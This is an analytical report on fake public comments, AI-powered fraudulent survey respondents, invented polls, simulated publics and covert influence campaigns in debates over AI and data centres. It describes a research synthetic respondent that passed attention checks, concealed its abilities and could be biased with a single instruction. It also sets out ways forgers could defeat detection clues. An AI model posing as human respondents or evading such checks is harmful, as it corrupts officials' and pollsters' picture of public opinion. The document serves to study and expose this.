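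The argument applies only to people who have a say over AI policy. Many people's governments never asked them about AI, so fake comments cannot take that say away from them. Others live under governments that consult the public when it suits them. Altman describes how Hungary's government used Voks 2025, a consultation on whether Ukraine should join the European Union, to manufacture a mandate for Viktor Orbán's opposition to Ukrainian membership. In November 2024, Qatar held a referendum a few weeks after the emir announced it, and 90.6% of voters approved ending elections for the country's legislative council. A perfect identity check would not have given the public more control in either country.

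National borders also limit the argument. Tran and colleagues note that American rules formally govern firms operating in the United States, but the risks those rules address cross borders. A Kenyan whose job or safety depends on an American AI company's decisions has no member of Congress to write to. The argument is about the publics of countries that consult their people and sometimes listen, though if Americans lost their say over AI companies, people elsewhere would live with the results too.

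## Fake submissions in public comment periods

The largest known case of fake public comments did not involve language models. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) described bots that used dead people's identities to create false enthusiasm when the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the about 22 million comments in the 2017 docket were fake, or about four in five.

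The attorney general's report *Fake Comments* also explains where the industry's share came from. The internet providers' consultants hired marketing firms to find willing supporters, supposedly by offering gift cards and entries in prize draws. Nearly all of the firms made up the responses instead. The attorney general did not find that the internet providers knew about this. But a recruiter paid to deliver names has good reason to invent consent, so a company can end up paying for forged responses without anyone there having asked for them.

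Repetitive wording revealed many of those comments as fake. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested whether software could write fake comments without such repetition. Idaho was asking the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, and the public could comment through a federal website. Weiss further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on comments that people had sent about other Medicaid proposals, then used a bot to submit what it wrote. Over four days the website accepted 1,001 of these comments, 55% of the 1,810 it received in all. Weiss told the federal agency afterwards and withdrew them.

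Weiss also hired 108 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to tell the machine's comments from human ones. After practising on more obvious examples, they classified the machine's comments correctly 49.63% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The paper's title, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, slightly overstates this result, because the readers saw only the text. Staff with access to the website's records might have noticed one program sending a thousand comments in four days. But GPT-2 was much weaker than current models, so there is no reason to expect readers to do better against today's.

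### Advocacy software in California

Companies now sell AI writing help to people who organise comment campaigns. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but it received tens of thousands of emails opposing these rules. More than 20,000 of them came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

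The fullest account is a Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology ran under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The headline goes further than the reporting, because the newspaper established that the emails came through CiviClick's platform but not how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing individual letters instead of form letters, and the company did not answer the newspaper's questions. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had earlier told a trade magazine that the campaign contacted more than half a million people in the region from a "database of advocates". If so, about 4% of them sent an email, which is not implausible for people who had supported earlier campaigns.

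The district's cybersecurity team wrote to a small number of the supposed senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three knew nothing about the messages. The district said it could not draw a conclusion from so few replies. If the five were a random sample of all the senders, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorised emails would run from about 15% to 95%. Even the low end would mean some 3,000 unauthorised emails. But the sample was probably not random, since people who had never heard of the air district may have been more likely to answer a puzzling question from it, or more likely to delete it as spam.

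Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it had made it easy for constituents to voice their concerns about a costly rule that the district had explained badly. Some of the opposition was real. About 250 people joined the board's meeting in person or online, and many of those who objected were worried about the price of new appliances. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, but the vote alone does not show whether the emails influenced the decision.

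A smaller campaign around San Francisco produced clearer evidence of forgery. The Common Sense Coalition, an industry association, used an AI-powered platform called Speak4 to email board members of the Bay Area Air District, which was considering several new pollution standards. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least ten used people's names without their consent, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, a reprint of a Sierra Club press release. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said the letter sent in his name "was forged."

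Ten of 85 is about 12%, which is a minimum because other people may have been unaware of emails in their names. The count came from a newspaper, not from the Sierra Club, which supports stricter air rules, wanted prosecutors to investigate, and so had a motive to present the campaign in the worst light. The emails went privately to board members and never entered a public docket, so nobody outside the district could compare them or recognise a neighbour's name until the records request succeeded. As with CiviClick, "AI-powered" describes the platform, and how much of the text AI wrote remains unclear.

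CiviClick also delivered emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion in North Carolina, where local officials heard similar denials from constituents. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that energy projects and green regulations have recently drawn high volumes of comments, "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence". AI companies have a large stake in such proceedings because data centres need a lot of power and their developers often need permits to generate it.

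### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a $165 billion data centre campus under construction in southern New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI. Its developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, has applied for an air quality permit to power the campus with natural gas fuel cells. These would pollute less than the gas plants originally proposed, but would still emit more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque and Las Cruces, the state's two largest cities, combined. The state's Environment Department took comments on the application until 6 July 2026.

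Bowling (2026) interviewed three residents of different cities for *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*. All three said canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts had stopped them as they were buying petrol or leaving a grocery store and asked what they thought of the data centre. They said they had expressed doubts or opposition. The canvassers then asked for their email addresses, supposedly to send them more information. Dawn Martinez of Albuquerque said hers also asked her to rate the conversation, so she expected a survey. Soon afterwards, each received an email thanking them for commenting on the permit. Their names were at the bottom of identical letters urging the department to approve the project, with its 4,000 construction jobs and investments in schools and drinking water.

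If these accounts are accurate, the comments were fake despite using real residents' names, because those residents had neither consented to them nor agreed with them. Other residents had written to the department's comment website to disown supportive letters submitted in their names. Department officials said they learned of the problem only when the reporter contacted them, a week before the comment period ended.

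Politicians then found their own names in the docket. In the City of Albuquerque's *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments* (2026), Fiebelkorn said that someone had filed comments supporting the permits in her name at 10:13 a.m. on 3 July, although she opposes the project. Source NM's *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (2026) reported that state representative Cristina Parajón's legislative aide received emails over the Independence Day weekend thanking the aide and Parajón for comments that neither had made. The department removed the comments after Parajón complained. On 9 July the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, opened an investigation.

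Oracle acknowledged using canvassers but denied wrongdoing. It said that it trained and supervised its teams and did not authorise or condone comments without the resident's consent. In Oracle's *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026), vice president Michael Egbert added that the campaign's website let anyone send a comment to the department and had passed on every one, "including hundreds of comments opposing the project". Egbert described the disputed submissions as a small number and said that those Oracle had finished reviewing were legitimate comments from residents who shared a name with somebody else, while others needed further investigation.

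A shared name is a poor explanation for the letter filed under Johnny Acosta's name, though it could explain other letters in public dockets that the named person never wrote. Acosta, who lives in Las Cruces, said he gave a canvasser his email address and saw the letter the next day. A namesake's comment would not normally produce a thank-you email to Acosta. The canvassers may still have acted against instructions, much as the marketing firms did in 2017. According to Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle discloses $3.44 million in spending promoting Project Jupiter* (2026), all of that money went to one political consulting firm, BrabenderCox. That is a large sum for a campaign in one state, though it covers promotion of the project in general, not only the comments.

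In August, the New Mexico Environment Department said in *NMED bolsters public comment protections* (2026) that people had reported about 42 of more than 17,500 comments as possibly fraudulent, or roughly one in 400. This initial count included only cases where people found out that somebody had used their names and reported it. The department had begun emailing commenters to ask them to confirm their comments.

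Torrez's office instead examined all 17,419 comments that it counted in the comment period. In a letter to the department on 14 October, which Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, describes in detail, Torrez reported three patterns:

- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments, about 60%, contained the same letter in favour of the project. They came from some 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each. Most listed phone numbers from outside New Mexico, and many matched a list of supporters associated with the campaign's website.
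- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- Twenty-two comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations came from a single computer. Several of the officials told Torrez's office that they had not written or authorised them.

Torrez concluded that a substantial share of the comments were "not sent by members of the public acting on their own". This is true, but it is true of ordinary mass comment campaigns as well as forgery. The pattern of 9,000 addresses with about one comment each is what we would expect if thousands of people had used their own phones and computers, and less so if a handful of canvassers had typed in names on a few tablets. But software that spreads submissions over many internet connections could also produce it, and the out-of-state phone numbers need explaining. Some people keep an old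 number when they move to New Mexico, though probably not most of 10,000. The campaign may have attracted supporters from elsewhere, whose comments would be real but would be weak evidence of what New Mexicans want.

The opposing comments could also have an innocent explanation. Seventeen addresses sent an average of about 276 comments each. If an environmental group collects comments through its own website and forwards them, the department's records may show only the address of the group's server. The records would look the same if one opponent had submitted 276 comments under made-up names. Investigators would have to contact the people named to find out which happened.

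The 22 comments are the hardest to excuse because several of their supposed authors have disowned them. It is less clear who benefited. A supporter of the project might have wanted to borrow the authority of elected officials, but forging a comment from a councillor who opposes it carries a high risk of getting caught. An opponent might have forged the comments to embarrass Oracle. Torrez wrote that the letter did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment or what anyone had intended. Torrez said it did establish that a number of the comments "cannot be read as a measure of public opinion" until somebody verifies the record.

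The three groups together contain about 15,000 comments. If they do not overlap, between 2,100 and 2,700 of the docket's 17,419 comments fall outside them. Supporters are well ahead in a simple count, but with about 85% of the docket in doubt, the balance among real commenters could be almost anything. Nobody knows how many of the 15,000 are fake, and quite possibly most are real.

The number of comments formally mattered in this case, unlike in most federal rulemaking. The department had recommended a public hearing partly because it took the volume of comments as a sign of significant public interest. In an earlier round of permitting, Source NM reported, the state's environment secretary cited more than 7,000 comments in approving a hearing and postponed a decision by several months. Because only the total mattered, each copy of the letter supporting the permit strengthened the case for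 a hearing that could delay the permit. Torrez asked the department to set the flagged comments aside, mark them as unverified, and ask the hearing officer to rule on whether they should count towards significant public interest. Torrez also advised the department to consider reopening the comment period if nobody could verify the records.

The permit was still undecided in early November. In September, four weeks before Torrez's letter, KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reported that the court had allowed permitting to resume. Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the developers had, for the first time, asked for more time, and that their finished buildings had no power. Neither the court's decision nor the developers' request settled what should happen to the flagged comments.

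### Clues that depend on repetition

No evidence so far shows that AI wrote any of the Project Jupiter comments, and sending one form letter ten thousand times doesn't require AI. But the case is useful for asking what investigators could have found if a language model had reworded every letter. The same question is applied to the other cases in the table.

| Clue | What it revealed | If every letter were unique |
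|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | About 60% of the Project Jupiter comments used one letter | Lost |
| Internet addresses | 17 addresses sent about 4,700 Project Jupiter comments, and one computer sent 22 | Survives, unless the sender spreads comments over many connections |
| Time of arrival | More than 75,000 net neutrality comments entered the docket in the same second | Survives, unless the sender spaces them out |
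| Unusual volume | Southern California's air district received thousands of emails instead of a handful | Survives, but real anger also produces volume |
| Supporter lists | Many Project Jupiter letters matched a list associated with the campaign's website | Survives if investigators can get the list |
| Complaints | People reported about 42 Project Jupiter comments | Survives only where the name belongs to a real person who finds out |
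| Asking the senders | Three of five people in Southern California disowned their emails | Survives, but few people reply |

If each comment had mentioned a different cousin in construction or a different local school, investigators would have lost the clue that exposed the largest group. Nine thousand internet addresses with about one comment each do not look suspicious on their own, so the group would have looked like thousands of New Mexicans who independently liked the project. Torrez's office could still have matched the names to the supporter list, but it would have needed a reason to look for such a list.

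The remaining clues are also less widely available. Anyone reading a docket can notice identical letters, and journalists and campaigners often have. But internet addresses and exact arrival times are usually in the agency's own records, so an outsider who suspects fraud would have to persuade the agency, a court or an attorney general to look at them. Torrez's first request to the department was to preserve these records.

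A careful forger could get around all of the surviving clues. Services that route traffic through many household internet connections are easy to buy, and a program can send comments over several weeks as easily as in one night. The greatest risk to a forger is probably a complaint from a real person whose name was used, which the forger can avoid by inventing people. An agency might detect invented people by checking names against addresses, but the agencies in these cases did not do so before accepting a comment.

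Repetition is already failing as a clue at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) examined how the agency handles public comments. Most tax rules attract few comments, and four of ten proposed rules that GAO picked at random had received five or fewer. However, a 2023 proposal on reporting sales of digital assets such as cryptocurrency received 44,821. IRS officials told GAO that some commenters had used AI, which increased both the number of comments and the work of reading them, because AI words each person's comment differently even when they all make the same point.

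The IRS has software that groups identical and nearly identical comments. It helped with the digital asset rule, but officials had used it for only about five proposed rules, partly because loading the comments can take longer than sorting them by hand. In January 2026 they told GAO they had no way to identify comments that people had written with AI. They also believe they must consider and address every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it. This is a problem because an AI tool can turn one argument into thousands of comments that look unique.

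So far the damage seems slight. The officials said the number of comments had not substantially delayed the digital asset rule or a clean hydrogen rule that drew 29,989 comments, many based on templates from interest groups. But they added that they had enough staff at the time. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for identifying and handling mass comments, including those written with AI.

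GAO's evidence is about AI writing and does not show that any of the 44,821 commenters were fake. Some commenters complained that AI submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make it harder for officials to hear real people like them, though they could not have known which of the other comments were fake.

### How often AI writes the comments

The best evidence that AI-written comments aren't flooding public comment periods comes from the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. The Washington think tank used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings, one on moving telephone networks to internet technology and one on satellite licensing. Pangram classed 131 (91%) as fully human, two as fully AI-generated, and the other 11 as showing some sign of AI.

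Pangram also scores overlapping passages within a document, with similar results. It flagged 45 of 972 passages (4.6%) in the telephone proceeding and 11 of 919 (1.2%) in the satellite proceeding. These scores show where people use AI within a long filing. In one from the satellite company Embratel, the opening sections on foreign ownership and licensing deadlines scored as human, while later ones, including a numbered list of proposals on reporting satellite positions, scored up to 79% on the AI scale. The institute interprets this to mean that the company's lawyers wrote the parts that needed their expertise and used AI to help with the routine ones. This seems likely, though a detector might also mistake formulaic legal prose for AI writing.

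Detectors make mistakes in both directions. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human documents, it would produce one or two false alarms among 144, as many as it classed as fully AI-generated. It could also have missed AI-generated text that somebody had edited to sound human. Still, the errors would have to be enormous to hide a large number of AI-generated comments in these two dockets, so most of the comments were probably written by people. Claude wrote the institute's post about the study from the researchers' prompts, according to a disclosure at the top of the post.

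The harder problem is that these dockets were unlikely to contain fakes. Most of the commenters were companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which sign their own names because they want the FCC to know who they are. A satellite operator would gain almost nothing by faking public comments on satellite spacing, since the FCC's engineers care about the argument and would wonder why so many members of the public had opinions on the subject. The filings were also long and technical, averaging 13 passages each, so a forger could not produce a convincing one without knowing the subject.

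The incentives are different in a mass docket, where an organiser wants the total to look like public feeling, a three-sentence comment is enough, and nobody expects the writer to be an expert. The institute makes the same point and adds that AI flooding is more likely where volume can simulate popular support. Its result is therefore good evidence that AI has not taken over the dockets where specialists argue with one another, but much weaker evidence about dockets on a data centre permit or a ban on gas boilers.

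Running the same detector over a mass docket would help, but it would show only whether a person or an AI wrote each comment. The marketing firms' comments of 2017 would presumably pass as human, although most of the people named had never agreed to them. To count fake participants, an agency would have to pick commenters at random and ask whether the comments were theirs, as the Southern California air district tried to do, and it would need far more than five replies.

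## Fake respondents and fake polls

Pollsters count every answer, unlike regulators, who can set aside copies of the same letter. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether AI could supply fake respondents. He built a synthetic respondent, an AI program that answers a survey as if it were a person, and gave it the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people.

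### A program that answers like a person

The program has two parts. One reads the survey page, including any pictures and videos, and enters the answers. The other, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), chooses the answers. For each survey, the program draws a random persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party. It gives the model this persona and the model's earlier answers, which keeps the answers consistent. One persona, aged 88 with three children, reported spending no time at children's sporting events because the children had grown up.

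Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times with new personas and evaluated 43,800 answers in all. The often quoted pass rate of 99.8% comes from 20 attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. The program took each check 300 times and made ten errors in 6,000 attempts. It also hid its abilities by declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. It hid them less well on state capitals, getting 74.8% right, which few Americans could do.

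Adding one sentence to the instructions biased the answers. The personas named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time, but only 11.7% after Westwood told the program never to answer negatively about China. An instruction to favour the Republicans raised their candidate's share of the 2028 presidential vote from 38.3% to 97.3%. The personas still reported roughly the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked only the balance of Democrats and Republicans would have missed the bias.

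These tests are better evidence of the quality of the program's answers than of its ability to get into a real poll. To save time, Westwood mostly ran the language model without the part that imitates human typing and mouse movements. The program filled in pages on Qualtrics, a common survey website, that displayed the badge of a bot test. But Westwood did not send it into a commercial panel, where it would have needed an account, a believable history and an invitation.

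Each completed survey cost about five cents. A typical reward of $1.50 would leave a fraudster with about $1.45, so money is probably the most common motive. In a Pew Research Center Q&A, Courtney Kennedy, the center's vice president of methods, calculated that someone with five bot accounts, each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month. A fraudster like this doesn't care about the poll's results, but could sell access to the accounts to someone who does.

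### How many fakes reverse a poll

The arithmetic for reversing a poll's result with fake respondents is the same as for a comment docket. If n real people answer and one side leads by d, as a share of the sample, n × d fakes for the trailing side produce a tie and one more reverses the result. In a poll of 1,500 people with a two-point lead, 1,500 × 0.02 = 30 fakes produce a tie and 31 reverse it. Undecided people don't change this calculation. If the pollster stops at 1,500 answers, the fakes replace real people instead of adding to them, and 30 are enough to reverse the result.

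The examples below are illustrations.

| Poll | Real result | Fakes needed to reverse it | Fakes as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National election, 1,500 people | 51–49 | 31 | 2% |
| National poll on regulating AI, 1,500 people | 60–30, with 10% unsure | 451 | 23% |
| County poll on a data centre, 400 people | 50–45, with 5% unsure | 21 | 5% |

Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. For a poll of average size, that corresponds to leads of about 0.6 to 3.3 points. The margin of error on a lead is roughly twice the margin on a single candidate's share, or nearly five points here, so chance alone could have reversed any of these leads. The fakes would have changed the headlines, but the polls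 were already too close to show who was ahead.

A 60–30 result on regulating AI is far harder to reverse. The language model would still cost only about $23 for 451 surveys, but the attacker would need 451 accounts that the panel company accepts and invites to the same poll. Fake opponents would then make up nearly a quarter of the sample, and comparison with other polls on the question would probably reveal the manipulation. Adding only 301 opponents would bring support just below half, so the poll would no longer show that most people want AI regulated.

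Weighting can amplify the effect of fake respondents. If a pollster has too few young men and counts each one three times, ten fakes who claim to be young men count as thirty. Something similar seems to have happened in Britain with a 2024 YouGov poll for the Bible Society, which found that 12% of people went to church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. The reported rise among the young attracted a lot of attention. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* later reported fraudulent respondents in the groups that the survey had emphasised, enough to change the main result by a few points. Fraudsters claim to belong to hard-to-reach groups because they expect more surveys and larger rewards. YouGov did not attribute the fraud to AI and took responsibility for using its anti-fraud measures badly.

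### AI respondents in commercial panels

Measurements from 2026 differ on how many respondents are AI. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Software for detecting automated respondents flagged 11% to 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but no more than 1% from any other platform. Even the flagged responses probably came from older, cruder bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the researchers also had three AI chatbots take the survey, and the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure of quality, while the flagged respondents did badly.

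Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, funded the study, employs its lead author and developed the detection software. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and objected that nobody could verify the findings, because Prolific had not made the software available to outside researchers. In a trial, the software flagged all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. This is a good result against those five agents, but weaker evidence that the software would detect a program built to evade it.

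A second study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found far higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they used, compared with 2.4% of people the researchers tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives the rate for Prolific as 6%. If every AI agent on Prolific failed, along with 2.4% of the real people, agents would make up about 3.7% of its respondents, well above Prolific's own figure. But real people may account for some of the gap, since someone rushing through surveys for money is more likely to fail a test than a volunteer with a researcher in the room.

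Dishonest people were a bigger problem than AI in slightly older data. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources in November 2024. It asked whether they had done four things that almost nobody has, such as visiting the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one. Only 1% of answers to an open question were probably AI-written, though Mercer warns that subtler ones could have escaped notice. Leib Litman, cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, traced many bad responses on Mechanical Turk to people in India. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of the suspicious respondents used the Indian English name. Litman's team also interviewed some of them by video to confirm that they were people.

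CloudResearch has since found AI agents too. Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that they make up less than 0.1% of its traffic. Most were crude, but a handful were "genuinely impressive". The company profits from reassuring its customers, although reporting no agents would have reassured them more.

Pollsters and panel companies mostly reply to Westwood that an attack can be possible without being common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish a person who gets help from AI, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that stays in a panel undetected and takes surveys by itself. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second kind. They are right, and the distinction matters because panel companies can compare an account's devices and answers over many surveys. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat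 of large language models to online survey research* also describes checks on phone numbers, public records and location.

Rothschild and colleagues' complaint that Westwood withheld the code is less fair. Westwood offers the code that generates the answers and withholds only the scripts that submit them to a survey, so others can test the main results. Two of the reply's five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply.

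Westwood's critics are right that some early warnings were premature. Researchers suspected bots in their own Prolific data for *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but now accept that the patterns they found did not prove it. Ordinary commercial agents may also be poor tools for fraud. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity and found that they often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys meant for people. But Westwood's program, which was instructed to pass as human, never identified itself as AI in its trials.

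Low detection rates, however, are only as reliable as the detectors. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. Combining clues from an agent's behaviour worked better, although a fraudster could instruct an agent to avoid giving any one of them.

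The evidence suggests that autonomous AI respondents were rare on the better panels in 2026, probably a few percent at most. Most were presumably run by people who wanted money and had no reason to favour the same side, so they would have done little harm to a national poll. But a hostile campaign needs only 2% of the answers to reverse a two-point lead, and current measurements could easily miss that in a single poll.

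### Polls that nobody took

Inventing a poll is easier than corrupting a real one. In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published poll results for the Los Angeles mayoral election and the Wisconsin and Nevada governor's races without interviewing anyone. The Los Angeles poll gave Mayor Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points, and Bass shared it as evidence that the campaign was "gaining momentum". A few days later the firm admitted that the results were fake and called them a "short-term social experiment".

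Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* reports that a fake Wisconsin poll from Median Strategies put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in the Democratic primary, which Crowley won by half a point. If Hong really was half a point behind when the poll came out, someone using fake respondents to produce the same lead in a real poll would have had to supply almost a quarter of the answers. Median Strategies needed only a website and a social media account. Rahil Prakash, the 21-year-old recent graduate behind it, told The Guardian (*Website behind widely shared fake election polls run by 21-year-old*, 2026) that the aim was to see whether fake polls could spread that easily.

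The fake polls spread, but Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*, report that the New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne left them out of their databases because the firm had not explained who ran it or how it worked. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, had sent the firm questions and got no reply, but she admitted that the firm might have come up with plausible answers if it had responded. On the prediction market Kalshi, though, the price of a bet on Bass winning rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of the firm's post.

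Nothing in these reports shows that Prakash used AI, and inventing three sets of percentages doesn't require it. AI would be more useful for answering Radcliffe, because a language model could write a credible account of the method and produce a file of 1,500 individual responses that add up to the published result. An aggregator would then have to contact the sample supplier or the people who supposedly did the interviews, which takes longer than reading a website.

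### Simulated publics

Some companies sell estimates of public opinion that they get by asking a language model what people would say. These estimates become fake participation if the company, or a lobbyist who quotes them, presents them as the answers of real people. Results labelled as simulated are not fake participation, but they can still mislead officials who use them in place of a poll.

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared simulated answers with those of 1,500 American adults. Morris gave several OpenAI models the age, sex, race, education, income, state and politics of each real respondent and asked how that person would answer. On average, the models' percentages were off by 4 to 23 points. The best model put approval of President Trump at 39%, fairly close to the 42% among real respondents. But it put disapproval among Black respondents at 85%, when the true figure was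 70%.

The same model did much worse on a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes:

| Answer | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know or not sure | 29% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the result and missed the large group with no opinion. Morris suggests the model was inaccurate because the question was newer than its training data and did not divide people neatly by party. Many questions about AI policy are like this. A simulated poll might correctly predict what Republicans think of Trump, but would be a poor guide to whether they want a pause on new data centres.

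Verasight, which published the test, sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulations fail. But *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) reached similar conclusions using 18 models and a large academic survey. The models relied heavily on party stereotypes and did worse for less common groups such as Black Republicans. Giving a model the same facts about a person in a different order could change the overall result by more than ten points. An organisation could therefore try several orders and publish the result it wanted.

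Both tests used models that are now old, and newer ones may well do better, but Morris found that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did worse than the much smaller GPT-4o mini. Polls will still be needed even if models improve, because if people change their minds about AI after a serious accident, a model can reflect the change only if it has evidence collected from people.

### What polls can tell officials about AI

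More Americans think data centres are bad for the environment, home energy costs and nearby quality of life than think they are good for them, according to Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. Fake respondents are unlikely to explain this result, because Pew uses probability samples.

An opt-in poll asking the same questions would probably give similar national results. Kennedy says that the two kinds of poll can give similar results for all adults on a given topic, but that opt-in polls have produced errors about young adults and about rare behaviour and beliefs. An official could therefore reasonably use a good opt-in poll to learn whether most adults want AI regulated, but it would be a poor source on what people under 30 think about AI and jobs, or on how many people would support sabotaging a data centre.

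The wording of the question also affects the result, because bogus respondents tend to say yes. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions. Suppose that 7% of a sample says yes to everything and the rest split evenly on whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. The poll will show 53.5% in favour of stricter regulation, but if the pollster asks instead whether the government should leave AI companies alone, it will show 53.5% in favour of that. Asking each question to half the sample would reveal the problem at little extra cost.

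Wording can also change how honest people answer, as with the Schwartz Reisman poll's questions about who should regulate AI. Pollsters will probably find more support for regulation if they ask whether companies should test AI for safety than if they ask whether America should slow down while China catches up. Both questions are legitimate, but an official would be wrong to cite the answers to either as general support for a particular bill.

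A poll's sponsors choose the wording and can withhold an unwelcome result. Peoples and colleagues note that campaigns and political groups with a stake in the outcome pay for many election polls, and that pollsters often release few details about their methods. A data centre developer or a group opposing a data centre can do the same with real respondents. An official who receives such a poll should ask to see all the questions in order and ask how the pollster recruited people.

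Local polls about data centres are probably the most vulnerable to fake respondents. A national panel of 10,000 people would have only about three members in the average American county, so county commissioners will seldom have a probability sample of their residents. A pollster may have to rely on whoever answers a text message or an online advertisement. Twenty-one fake respondents could reverse a five-point lead in a poll of 400 people, and there would probably be no other poll of the county to compare it with.

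## Covert campaigns in the debate over AI policy

In January 2026, dozens of accounts on the social network X posted complaints that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. The people behind the accounts were probably in China, and hardly anyone saw the posts. American companies and campaigners have also hidden their part in the debate over AI policy, and some of them reached far more people.

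### Accounts linked to China

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The operators of one, which OpenAI called the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese and hid their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China. They asked for short English comments written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, and for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in future years. Accounts on X then posted this material with links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

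The other group, which OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Its operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user described the accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI put this campaign in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations by how far they spread. This category, Category One, means activity on one platform with no sign of spreading further. OpenAI found that neither campaign gained much genuine engagement.

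On 27 August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy. Walker (2026) reported the announcement in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, a headline that goes well beyond the evidence. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the accounts by searching a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots. According to *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* (Stan, 2026), the search returned 90 posts, all from January, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement.

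"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. This may be too strong, because the search covered only one hashtag and 59 of the 200 accounts, and some of the others may have had readers. But X's announcement had 3.2 million views, and its screenshots almost certainly showed the posts to more people than the bot farm did.

The two disclosures probably describe the same campaign, since OpenAI also lists #capacityauction among the hashtags it saw. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, likewise says in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that OpenAI seems to have exposed some of the same network in June. Counting the disclosures as two attacks on American data centres would therefore be a mistake.

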